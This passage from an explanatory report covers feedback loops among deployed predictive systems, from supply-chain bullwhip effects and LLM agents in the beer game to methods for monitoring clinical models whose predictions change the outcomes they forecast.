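Suppose a shop usually sells 100 packs a day. It forecasts demand by averaging the last five days' sales, and every evening it orders enough to bring its stock, including packs on the way, up to two days of forecast demand. One day customers buy 120 packs. The average rises from 100 to 104, so the target rises from 200 to 208, and the shop orders 128 packs, 120 to replace what it sold and eight to reach the new target. If the wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, it orders 139 packs, and if its supplier does the same with the wholesaler's orders, the supplier orders 155. Five days later the busy day drops out of the shop's average, and the shop orders eight packs fewer than it sold.

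Let p be the number of periods in the average and L the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of one period arrives at the start of the period L later. Each order then equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand p periods earlier. If demand in different periods is independent, the variances of the two parts add up:

order variance ≥ (1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²) × demand variance

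The two sides are equal for the simple rule above. A shop that also adjusts its safety stock to the variability of recent demand adds further swings. With p = 5 and L = 2, each stage multiplies the variance by at least 2.12, so three stages multiply it by at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. For the simple rule, the exact figure after three stages is about 13.5, because each stage's orders rise and then dip five periods later, and the next stage reacts to both.

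The formula also assumes that companies can return surplus stock without charge, but Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in their simulations. The choice of forecast matters much more. With a 20-period average, each stage multiplies the variance by only 1.22. A shop that never changed its target would pass demand on exactly as it was, but it would miss any lasting change in what customers want.

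Showing every company the shop's sales reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. All three then forecast from the same 120 packs instead of from one another's inflated orders, but each still has to refill its own stock and pipeline when the forecast changes. The shop adds two days' worth of the change to its order, the wholesaler adds two more on top of that order, and the supplier another two. The supplier's order is now 144 instead of 155. In the formula, the three lead times add up to L = 6, which gives a variance 6.28 times that of customer demand. This is half the exact variance without shared data.

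Real companies seem to amplify swings in demand much less than this. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) covers 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. The variance of a company's orders exceeded that of its demand by 15.8% on average, and about a third showed no amplification. The data were quarterly, which could hide swings that last a few weeks. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no bullwhip effect in most retail industries, partly because companies smooth out seasonal peaks. None of this evidence separates orders placed by software from orders placed by people.

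### Language models in the beer game

Since the 1960s, business schools have taught the bullwhip effect with the *beer game*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company in the chain, and pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders. Only the retailer sees customer demand. Late deliveries travel back from the factory to the retailer, so the game is a feedback loop.

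In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the results with those of 12 classes of Georgia Tech students. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'.

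Students are a weak benchmark, because people are notoriously bad at this game. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses a textbook ordering formula as one of its benchmarks. In normal weather, supply chains run by four newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, cost between 4% and 77% more than those run by the formula. The models ran at low reasoning effort and might do better with more.

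The agents are also erratic, which average costs don't show. Long and colleagues ran the same game 30 times with identical customer demand. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. In Qwen's runs, orders differed little at the retailer but much more at the distributor and factory, and the differences grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Constant demand would produce constant orders under the moving-average rule, so the agents created all of this variation. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each decision didn't help.

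Training helped only when it drew on the whole chain. When Long and colleagues trained one shared Qwen model on experience from all four roles, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Most real supply chains consist of separate companies, so the second result may be closer to what would happen in practice. A spending limit, which requires no cooperation between companies, cut the variation between Qwen's runs from 26% of the average cost to 12%.

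In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between one company's interests and the chain's. They gave one company a stronger reasoning model and left the other three with weaker ones. When that company was the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, its own costs fell, so its manager would have judged the upgrade a success, but the chain's total cost rose.

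When the companies could see one another's stock and backlogs, orders became steadier in every arrangement. For the weaker DeepSeek model, the median order variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1. In two experiments with people, it fell from 20.5 to 17.6 and from 30.9 to 19.8. But Long and colleagues found that sharing inventory data often made the bullwhip effect worse with their models, whereas sharing current customer demand lowered costs for all the models. The best data to share seems to depend on which model will use it.

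### A good warning and a missing answer

An accurate forecast can also start a bullwhip. Joo and colleagues simulated a typhoon that closed an importer's port half the time. All four companies received a warning that gave the correct probability of closure, first 50% and later either 70% or 30%. With the textbook formula, the best response was for only the importer to add a little stock, which saved about 1% of total cost. If every company added stock in proportion to the risk, the warning raised costs by about 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

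Most of the language models behaved more like the second case. When the storm seemed to be approaching, three of the four chains ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times the extra stock that a rule sized to the expected shortage would order. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, so the importer's agent saw both the warning and a surge of orders caused by it, and the orders didn't show the reason for them. The extra stock that the importer bought in response to those orders is a passed-on error, even though the forecast was right. The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains by about 3% to 16%, although the increase was statistically significant for only two.

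Software can also record an order that no agent chose to place. In *MANGO Arena*, a pilot by Amar (2026), 22 of one model's 288 calls failed in the first round because the answers exceeded a length limit. The software treated each failed call as an order of zero, and a supplier's agent could not tell a technical fault from a customer who needed nothing. After fixing most of the faults, Amar took some games in which no call had failed and repeated them with the same customer demand. One company's bullwhip ratio (the variance of its orders divided by that of customer demand) was 8 in one run and 134 in the other. The pilot used only three demand sequences per condition, too few to show how any model responds to a disruption.

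All of these experiments are simulations, and most use the same model for every company. They show how separate agents' errors could spread through orders, but nobody seems to have measured this spread between real companies' AI systems.

### When an empty shelf confirms a low forecast

A shop's sales records can understate demand because they show either demand or stock, whichever is lower. Statisticians call such data *censored*. If a shop sells all 90 of its salads, the records show that at least 90 people wanted one, but not how many more did.

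In this invented example, a shop's customers want 100 salads a week on average, but the shop's model starts with a forecast of 90. The shop stocks exactly what the model forecasts and throws away what it doesn't sell. Each new forecast is the average of the old forecast and the week's recorded sales.

| Week | Forecast and stock | Customers' demand | Recorded sales | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
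| 1 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The forecast can fall after a quiet week but can't rise after a busy one, because sales never exceed the forecast. An accuracy check against recorded sales would make matters worse. Over the four weeks, the forecasts average 85, recorded sales 75 and actual demand 100, so the forecasts would appear to be 10 too high when they are 15 too low.

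Extra stock weakens this loop. If the shop had always stocked 30 salads more than the forecast, the final forecast would have been 81 instead of 70. With complete records of demand, it would have been 89.

*FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset from real fresh-food retail, marks the hours when products were unavailable. After restocking at 6 a.m., usually fewer than 2% of products are out of stock, but the share rises to 26% by 8 p.m. A model that treated evening sales as demand would underestimate how much people want to buy in the evening.

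Correcting the records requires assumptions about what unserved customers would have bought. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a trained shop-managing agent that made such a correction before ordering potatoes. The shop had sold about 7.5 kg in a 16-hour day but was out of stock for two of those hours, so the agent multiplied by 16/14 and estimated demand at 8.5 kg. This works if customers come at the same rate all day, but would underestimate demand if the potatoes ran out during the evening rush.

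*The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) shows how little sales records may reveal about demand. Suppose that customers want either one unit of a product or none on any given day. A shop records no demand on 20% of days, a sale on another 20%, and no stock on the remaining 60%. The true share of days with demand could be anything from 20% to 80%. Using only the days with stock gives 50%, but that would be misleading if a manager had stocked the product on days when a sale seemed likely.

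Sharing sales data, the remedy for the bullwhip effect, can pass this error to other companies. *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026) notes that Walmart has given suppliers software for tracking store sales and stock. The paper models a retailer and a supplier that both learn about demand from the same sales, so a small order by the retailer limits what both can learn. A supplier that sees only the sales will mistake a sellout for weak demand, but one that also sees the stock can at least identify the days when sales may understate demand.

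A rival shop's data can be wrong in the opposite direction, because customers who find an empty shelf may buy their salad across the road, where a separate forecasting system counts them as new demand. Chen and colleagues explain that retailers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need, because suppliers often ration goods in proportion to orders. The manufacturer could then see orders above true demand and sales below it at the same time.

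### Routes that move the traffic jam

When a navigation app sends many drivers down a quiet street, the added traffic can slow it, making the app's prediction of a fast route self-defeating. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) explains that current systems don't use the routes they recommend to update their traffic predictions, and proposes that they do. An app could do this for its own routes, but it would still have to estimate its competitors'.

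Suppose a side street normally takes four minutes to drive, and app A raises this to nine minutes every Tuesday morning by sending drivers there. App B measures the nine minutes correctly and bases its estimate on the average of the last ten Tuesdays. App A then changes its advice and the street empties. After one week, app B's average is still 8.5 minutes, so it keeps sending drivers elsewhere. The error disappears after ten weeks if app B continues to receive measurements from the street. If it relies on its own users' phones and has steered all of them away, its estimate may stay wrong much longer, as with the patrols that record crime only where the software sends them.

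Evidence that navigation apps change traffic patterns comes mainly from simulations. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined real road networks and travel data with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In every city and with every service, traffic concentrated on fewer roads as more drivers followed the advice, but in light traffic the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulated central planner that cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, which suggests that uncoordinated advice wastes some road capacity. None of these results shows one app learning from congestion that another app caused.

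### Forecasts that move electricity demand

Home energy systems can heat water, cool rooms or charge a car when electricity is cheap. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) simulates homes that use a weather forecast to plan their consumption, and a separate pricing policy that learns from how much electricity they use.

In a hypothetical case, the forecast for an afternoon is 28°C and households plan to use 40 megawatt-hours. The temperature reaches 32°C, air conditioners work harder, and the households use 46. The pricing policy also relies on the forecast, so it learns that households use 46 megawatt-hours at this price on a 28°C afternoon. The next time the forecast is 28°C, the policy may raise the price to discourage demand that would not have occurred. Forecast errors in both directions would largely cancel out over a summer, but a forecast that always underestimated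 heatwaves would bias the prices.

The simulation includes this route from weather forecast to demand to price, and according to the paper, the errors may affect the pricing policy's performance. Of these traffic and electricity examples, this example is the closest to a chain between separate systems, though it isn't field evidence. Recording the actual temperature beside each day's consumption would let the policy separate the effects of weather and price.

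Automation can also make old demand data misleading, even when every forecast is right. Suppose a town would use 300 megawatts at 6 p.m. and 250 at 11 p.m. without a cheap night rate. When people had to remember to plug in their cars, the rate moved 20 megawatts to the later hour, leaving 280 and 270. Once car chargers respond automatically, the same rate moves 70 megawatts and creates a new peak of 320 at 11 p.m. The network's forecasting model would have learned from the earlier years. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (2026) warns of such second peaks and recommends changing prices gradually. It also warns that forecasts which assume a constant response to price become less reliable as automation spreads.

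## Measuring a model's accuracy after deployed models have changed the outcomes

The usual way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. This comparison can be misleading if people acted on those predictions, or on another model's, before the outcomes came in.

In a hypothetical hospital, a model issues alerts for 200 of every 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 100 of the 1,000 patients would have the event the model predicts, such as a kidney injury, and 60 of those 100 would be patients with alerts. The model's *precision*, the share of alerts followed by the event, would be 30%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of events for which it gave an alert, would be 60%.

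Staff then treat everyone with an alert, which prevents half of their events. The records contain 30 events among the 200 patients with alerts and 40 among the other 800. The observed precision is 15% (30 of 200), and the observed sensitivity is 43% (30 of 70). The model is as good as before, but the 30 patients whose events were prevented count as false alarms.

### What a fall in precision can mean

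Precision would also fall to 15% if the model had decayed and staff were ignoring its alerts. For example, new laboratory equipment might have changed one of its inputs, so that only 30 of the 200 patients it now picks would have the event. Another possibility is interference, where staff ignore this model but another vendor's system prompts them to treat the same patients, which prevents half of the events.

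The hospital should keep the model if its alerts prevented the events and repair it if it has decayed. If the other system led to the treatment, the model is accurate but achieves nothing. The total number of events helps a little in identifying decay, since there would be 100 per 1,000 patients if the model had decayed and only 70 otherwise. But the total can't show which system led to the treatment, and it also changes when the mix of patients changes.

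Real declines in a model's accuracy are common. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery and quickly went out of date as patients' outcomes improved.

Other cases are harder to interpret. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, typically one in 19 patients it flagged was a true case, and from February 2021 only one in 136 was. The hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure for the original group was still one in 22. The other model predicts readmissions. In its last year of data, there may have been a trend towards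 fewer readmissions than it predicted, which Davis and colleagues note could mean either better care or a less accurate model.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 paper, recommends formal statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment. Such a test would detect the fall from 30% to 15% but would not identify the cause. Fybish and Susnjak list a method, CB-PDD, that is meant to distinguish changes caused by a model from changes with outside causes. Another vendor's model would presumably count as an outside cause.

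### Why retraining can make matters worse

Retraining a model because its accuracy has fallen can undo what the old model achieved, as with the patients who had low blood pressure and rising lactate. Liley and colleagues give influenza vaccination as another example. Once vaccination has lowered the recorded risk, a retrained model's predictions may make it seem that nobody needs the vaccine any more.

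Liley and colleagues analyse repeated retraining when a higher score always leads to more intervention and intervention always lowers the risk. The scores may swing between two values forever, like the school's dropout predictions, or settle at a value that accounts for their own effect. A score that settles can still lead to too little treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts only partial treatment and keeps the risk at 30%.

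Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which developers improve their method of fitting the model, but the model's measured performance gets worse. A hospital could then reject a better model because the old one had changed the data.

### Comparing the methods

Hospitals and researchers have several ways to deal with altered outcomes. They differ mainly in what they assume and who bears the cost.

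| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Staff treat held-out patients as they would without the model | Held-out patients lose any benefit of the model |
| Tracking outcomes only | Nothing else has changed the outcomes | Little money, but no measure of accuracy |
| Treatment as a model input | The records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome | Detailed treatment records |
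| Running the model silently | Patients and other systems will stay the same after launch | Patients wait longer for a useful model |
| Causal correction | The estimate of the treatment's effect is right | A careful study of that effect |
| Cumulative-sum alarm | Untreated patients resemble treated ones, or differ from them by a constant amount | Slow alarms if staff treat nearly everyone at high risk |

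### Withholding the model from some patients

A holdout is the most direct method. The invented hospital could hold out 1,000 patients, calculating their scores but showing them to nobody. About 200 of these patients would have had alerts, and about 60 of those 200 would have the event, giving the true precision of 30%. The measured figure would usually fall between 24% and 36% because of chance.

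Holding out these patients would lead to about 30 events that treatment would have prevented. Holding out only 100 patients would reduce that number to about three, but the measured precision could then easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who were scored but not treated are no substitute for a random holdout, even though using their data takes no extra effort. Doctors chose not to treat these patients, often because they looked less ill than others with the same score.

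Holdouts can also supply clean data for retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that retrains its score every five years. A larger holdout gives the next model more data but leaves more women without a score in the meantime. Using published trial results and synthetic data, they found that holding out 10,271 of the 400,000 women would lead to the fewest cases. A second method gave 13,313 women but almost the same number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side because having too little training data does more harm than holding out too many women.

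They also argue that refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice, because an inaccurate score harms everyone who gets it, whereas a holdout limits the harm to a small group. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if the health service uses a holdout and updates its score often enough, the total harm from imperfect scores grows only as the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean four times the harm. If it never updates the score, or retrains on treated patients, the same increase in patients would mean at least about eight times the harm.

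This argument compares totals, but a holdout disadvantages the patients in it and mainly benefits later ones. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the attention they get. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout is impossible where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. They consider it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where the harm is small and doctors manage well without a score.

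A holdout can also fail if doctors learn which patients the model tends to flag and start treating similar patients in the holdout. Assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the model reduces this problem.

When a hospital runs two models, a holdout for one shows outcomes without that model but with the other still running. To separate their effects, the hospital needs an independent holdout for each, which creates four groups. If each holdout takes 5% of patients, only 250 of every 100,000 patients are in both. The model in the example would have issued alerts for about 50 of those patients, too few to measure its precision well.

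### Measuring without a holdout

A hospital could track the share of patients who have the event instead of the model's accuracy. In the example, that rate falls from 10% to 7%. Ansari and colleagues point out that a change of season or a new clinical practice could produce the same fall. A steady rate is also ambiguous, because even an accurate model won't change the rate if doctors distrust it or have no effective treatment.

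Doctors who followed the model's advice might have chosen the same treatment anyway, as *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains, so checking whether they followed it doesn't show whether the model changed the treatment. Tracking outcomes is still useful because it can reveal that a model is harming patients while its accuracy rises, as in the radiotherapy example.

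Adding treatment to the model's inputs also requires no holdout. But the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, as described earlier. It would then raise a patient's score while the treatment lowered the real risk, and the measured error would grow.

A hospital can also run a model silently, scoring patients without showing staff the scores. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes what hospitals can learn this way before launch, including the model's accuracy on local patients and the number of alerts to expect. A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and once the alerts begin, the model can influence the outcomes in new data.

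Silent tests are less reliable when a new model would replace one already in use, because the old model is still changing the outcomes. Suppose the invented hospital silently tests a new model that flags 200 different patients, including all 40 whose events the old model missed. The new model's precision is 20% and the old model's appears to be 15%, so the hospital switches. The old model's true precision was 30%, but treatment had prevented half of the events among the patients it flagged. If treatment also prevents half of the events among the patients the new model flags, total events rise from 70 to 80 per 1,000 patients.

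### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. Let E be the model's effect on the event rate among all patients. In the example, E is −3 percentage points, because the rate fell from 10% to 7%. If the model affects treatment only through its alerts, all the prevented events were among patients with alerts, so

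true precision = observed precision − E ÷ share of patients with alerts

true sensitivity = 1 − rate of events without an alert ÷ (observed event rate − E)

Both rates are shares of all patients. With the hospital's numbers,

true precision = 15% + 3% ÷ 0.20 = 30%

true sensitivity = 1 − 4% ÷ (7% + 3%) = 60%

The share of all-clears that are right stays at 95% and needs no correction, because the alerts don't change the care of patients who don't get one. It would need correcting if staff began to neglect patients without alerts, as Vaid and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

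The hospital can't calculate E directly from its records, because nobody observes the same patients without the model. A comparison with last year's event rate would work only if nothing else had changed. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's average effect on the patients who receive it and multiply this by the share of patients treated. They do this for the periods before and after deployment, then subtract the earlier result from the later one to get E. If nobody had the treatment before and 20% have it now, and it lowers their risk by 15 percentage points, E is 0.20 × −15, or −3 percentage points.

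An error in this estimate carries over into the corrected figures.

| Estimated effect of the model (E) | Corrected precision | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15% | 43% |
| −1 point | 20% | 50% |
| −2 points | 25% | 56% |
| −3 points (the true effect) | 30% | 60% |
| −4 points | 35% | 64% |
| −6 points | 45% | 69% |

Each point of error in E changes the precision by five points, because the correction applies to only a fifth of the patients. If alerts covered 5% of patients, each point of error would change it by 20 points.

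Such errors are likely because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make the treatment look weaker than it is. If the hospital estimates that treatment lowers risk by 10 points instead of 15, it calculates E as −2 points and the corrected precision as 25%.

Ansari and colleagues show that the error in precision grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. They expect almost no error if intensive care is always full, for example, because a model can then change who gets a bed but not how many people do. This assumes the estimate of the treatment's effect is equally wrong before and after deployment, which may not be true when the model sends different kinds of patients to intensive care.

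An outdated estimate of E can hide a decline in the model's precision. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 40 of the 100 events would occur among patients with alerts, and its true precision falls to 20%. Treatment prevents half of those 40 events, so the observed precision is 10% and E is −2 points. A hospital that still used −3 would calculate a precision of 25% and miss half of the decline.

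### How well the correction works in simulations

Ansari and colleagues first showed the size of the problem using records from a published hospital model. They altered the records to simulate staff treating more of the patients the model flagged and preventing their events. The AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although the model had not changed. At 0.24, the model appears much worse than guessing because treatment prevented events in the patients with the highest scores.

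The correction was then tested in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% lower than the true value, and the observed precision about 65% lower. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values and became erratic only at thresholds where the model gave very few alerts.

The simulated model's true accuracy never changed, so these results show that the correction can avoid falsely reporting decay, but not that it would detect real decay. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it can't be used for a sepsis score that changes every 20 minutes.

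The correction also worked, with a change to the formula, in the earlier scenario where something else prompts the same treatment. Suppose a second model in the invented hospital leads staff to treat some patients without alerts from the first, which prevents 10 of the 40 events among patients without alerts. The records now show 30 events among patients with alerts and 30 among the rest, so the uncorrected sensitivity is 50%. The combined effect of both models is −4 points. Using that figure in the original formulas would give a precision of 35% and a sensitivity of 70%, both too high, because those formulas count events prevented by the second model as if the first had prevented them.

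Ansari and colleagues therefore replace the current event rate among patients without alerts with the rate from before either model was in use. In the example, that rate gives 40 events among patients without alerts for every 1,000 patients overall. Adding the combined effect back to the current total gives 100 events, so the other 60 must belong to patients with alerts. Precision is again 30% and sensitivity 60%.

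A serious drawback of this correction is that it assumes the first model still misses 40 events per 1,000 patients, as it did in the old records. If the model got worse and missed 60 of the 100 events, the correction would still give 30% and 60%. When two models prompt the same treatment, the correction can remove the second model's influence on the figures, but it can't show that the first has begun to miss more patients.

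### Alarms that add up small errors

A hospital that only needs to know that something has gone wrong can use a *cumulative-sum* alarm, a method from industrial quality control that adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. If a model predicts a 10% risk and the real risk rises to 15%, the total grows by about five for every 100 patients. The alarm goes off when the total since any starting date passes a limit, so a good record last year doesn't offset recent errors.

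In a version by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, the alarm uses only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment can't have changed. They prove that the rate of false alarms stays under control if either of two assumptions holds:

- **Comparable patients.** Treated and untreated patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the analysis includes, would have had the same risk without treatment.
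- **Constant selection.** Doctors may leave healthier patients untreated, but this distorts the observed risk by the same amount throughout. If patients with a certain score have a real risk of 20% and the untreated ones among them have 15%, a real rise to 25% appears as a rise to 20%. The alarm detects the five-point change either way.

The second assumption can fail if doctors lose confidence in the model and rely more on their own judgement. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this loss of confidence coincided with the decay, and the chance of detecting the decay dropped by 30%. They consider such timing unlikely.

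Strong trust in the model causes a different problem, because if doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated high-risk patients are left for the alarm to monitor. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the scores and doctors who treated almost everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. Trust delayed the alarm substantially when risk changed most among the highest-risk patients. When it changed as much among low-risk patients, trust made little difference and may have brought the alarm forward. Ansari and colleagues criticise the method for weakening as trust grows, but the simulations support this only where the model's accuracy decays mainly among patients whom doctors usually treat.

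Retraining also delays alarms. After a large simulated change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later with retraining than without it. After a small change, the alarm went off in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to real records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was not retrained, but a continually retrained version remained accurate.

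*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several cumulative-sum alarms on a simulated readmission model. An alarm that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the model's precision had already fallen when the hospital deployed it, but was among the slowest in some other cases.

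Randomising treatment sped up detection when risk changed under the less common treatment, because more patients received that treatment, but slowed detection when risk changed under the more common one. The most sensitive of the corrected alarms checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. Its warnings are harder to interpret because they don't correspond to a familiar measure such as precision. The comparison involved only one model, and Feng and colleagues list interactions between several models as an open problem.

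### Estimating a model's influence on its own data

Successive versions of a model also contain information about how strongly it affects outcomes. In the earlier video example, retraining gave predictions of 10, 14 and 16 minutes. Hardt shows how to find the feedback coefficient b from two such steps. The first retraining raised the prediction by 4 and the next by 2, so

b = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

Subtracting the first prediction's influence from the second prediction leaves the stable signal, 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9. The predictions will therefore settle at 9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 18, so the platform can skip the remaining rounds and use 18 at once. It also learns that half of those 18 minutes would come from its own promotion of the video.

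The method works even when each retraining changes the predictions more than the last. Predictions of 10, 24 and 45 change by 14 and then by 21, so the ratio is 21 ÷ 14, or 1.5. If the developers use a regularization penalty d, they multiply the ratio by 1 + d. The predictions must still be changing, since three predictions of 18 would give zero divided by zero. Small errors can also distort the estimate. Predictions of 10, 14 and 16 give 0.5, but if limited data made the middle prediction 14.5, the estimate would be 0.33.

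The calculation assumes that only the model's own prediction changed between rounds. Suppose a school holiday adds two minutes to everyone's watching time just before the second retraining. The predictions are then 10, 14 and 18, and the estimate of b is 1, which wrongly implies that the predictions will never settle. If instead a rival platform's retrained model starts to promote the same video and reduces watching time by two minutes, the predictions are 10, 14 and 14. The estimate is then zero, as if the first platform had no influence.

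An upstream model can bias the estimate without such a coincidence. In the shopping site's one-way chain, a fault in the product system raised the review system's predictions by 8 in one round and by 4.8 in the next. The review system's operator would calculate a feedback coefficient of 0.6, twice the true value of 0.3, because half of the second rise came from the product system, whose own predictions were still increasing.

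Hardt shows that when the environment or the response to predictions varies over time, the ratio no longer identifies b without further assumptions. Repeating the estimate can at least reveal the problem. A system affected only by its own predictions would produce the same estimate each time, but the review system's next two estimates would be 0.45 and 0.4.

A randomised comparison avoids the problem by using a single period. If the platform deploys a prediction of 14 minutes for some visitors and 16 for others in the same week, they watch for 16 and 17 minutes on average. Each extra minute predicted therefore adds 0.5 minutes of watching. A holiday or a rival's new model changes both averages by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. This works only if one group's predictions don't affect the other group. A traffic forecast wouldn't meet this condition, because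 both groups drive on the same roads.

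## Tracing and stopping errors that cross between organisations

A platform that randomises its predictions can measure how they affect its visitors. When those predictions affect another company's forecasts, neither company has all the data needed to measure the effect, because only the platform knows what its system decided and only the other company knows how its forecasts changed.

### What each party can see

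| Party | Can see alone | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream operator | Its system's outputs, and sometimes what users did with them | Which other systems read the results |
| Downstream operator | Changes in its inputs and its accuracy | Why the inputs changed |
| Hospital or other shared customer | Several vendors' outputs and how staff responded | How the vendors' models work |
| Exchange or other market operator | Every order and trade on its own market | The same traders' activity elsewhere |
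| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand from all of them | Most of this, until something has gone wrong |

Michael Eisen could trace the booksellers' loop from outside because both prices were public. The research on the flash crash needed records identifying every account that traded E-minis. Some questions can't be answered from one exchange's records alone. For example, after a turbulent morning in August 2015, the SEC (2017) had consultants examine how problems in the share market, including trading halts, had affected options and futures linked to those shares.

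### Listing, logging and labelling

Each operator first lists who uses its outputs and which of its inputs other systems could influence. The inputs are harder to list, because no file records the link when one system affects another through real-world events. For each input, the operator has to work out who could change the number and whether software advises them. For creatinine, that would be the staff who give fluid and the alert that prompts them.

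Large banks already keep something similar. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued in April 2026, describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice. It also advises banks to consider how their models interact and whether they rely on the same data. But a bank's inventory covers only the models it uses, so it can miss a link that runs through a competitor's model.

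Next, the operator logs each prediction with its time, the model version and the action that followed. Without a record of the action, nobody can tell later whether the prediction had any effect. If one company logs times by the minute and another by the day, their records may not show which change came first.

The third step is to label records that software wrote or influenced. In the invented case of the woman whose mother had heart failure, a label such as "drafted by AI, not edited" could have prompted the coding software to ask for confirmation. Togunwa and Platt call for labelling standards that work with any vendor's scribe, and for contracts that require vendors to disclose how their scribes perform. A creatinine result would need a different label, such as "fluid given after an alert six hours earlier", because no software wrote the number.

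Labels disappear when an organisation combines records into a total. Suppose a hospital reports 200 cases of heart failure to a disease registry, and 60 of them come from unedited notes written by an AI scribe. The registry receives only the total. If the scribe's vendor later discovers a fault, the hospital can recheck its 60 cases, but the registry can't tell how much of its total is in doubt, and neither can anyone who trained a model on it. The hospital could send two counts, 140 and 60, but with many labels, some counts would be small enough to identify patients. Labels also become less useful once nearly every note has one, unless they distinguish drafts that a doctor rewrote from drafts that nobody edited.

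### Testing a suspected link

As in the video example, random variation distinguishes a real link from a coincidence such as a holiday. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small random amount to each of a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions vary with these amounts. Apart from chance, only feedback could cause such a relationship. The researchers tried the method on a predictive system in a search engine and recommend it for large systems with too many links between models for engineers to list them all in advance.

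Their method, which tests a system's influence on itself, can be adapted to two operators if one adds the random variation and the other supplies its outputs. Suppose an online shop raises its prices by 2% on days chosen by coin toss, and another company's software forecasts next month's prices partly from what shops charge. If the forecast is 1.1% higher on the days with raised prices, the pass-through is 1.1 ÷ 2 = 0.55. A pricing fault that added 10% would then raise the forecast by about 5.5%, provided the response stays proportional.

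In general,

pass-through = covariance of the downstream output with the random change ÷ variance of the random change

and the estimate's standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is roughly

natural variation in the downstream output ÷ (size of the random variation × √number of observations)

Both variations are measured as standard deviations. In the example, the random variation has a standard deviation of 1%, because the price change is either 0 or 2%. If the forecast naturally varies by 5% from day to day, the standard error after 100 days is 0.5, so a result of 0.55 could easily be chance. The companies would need about 650 days for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

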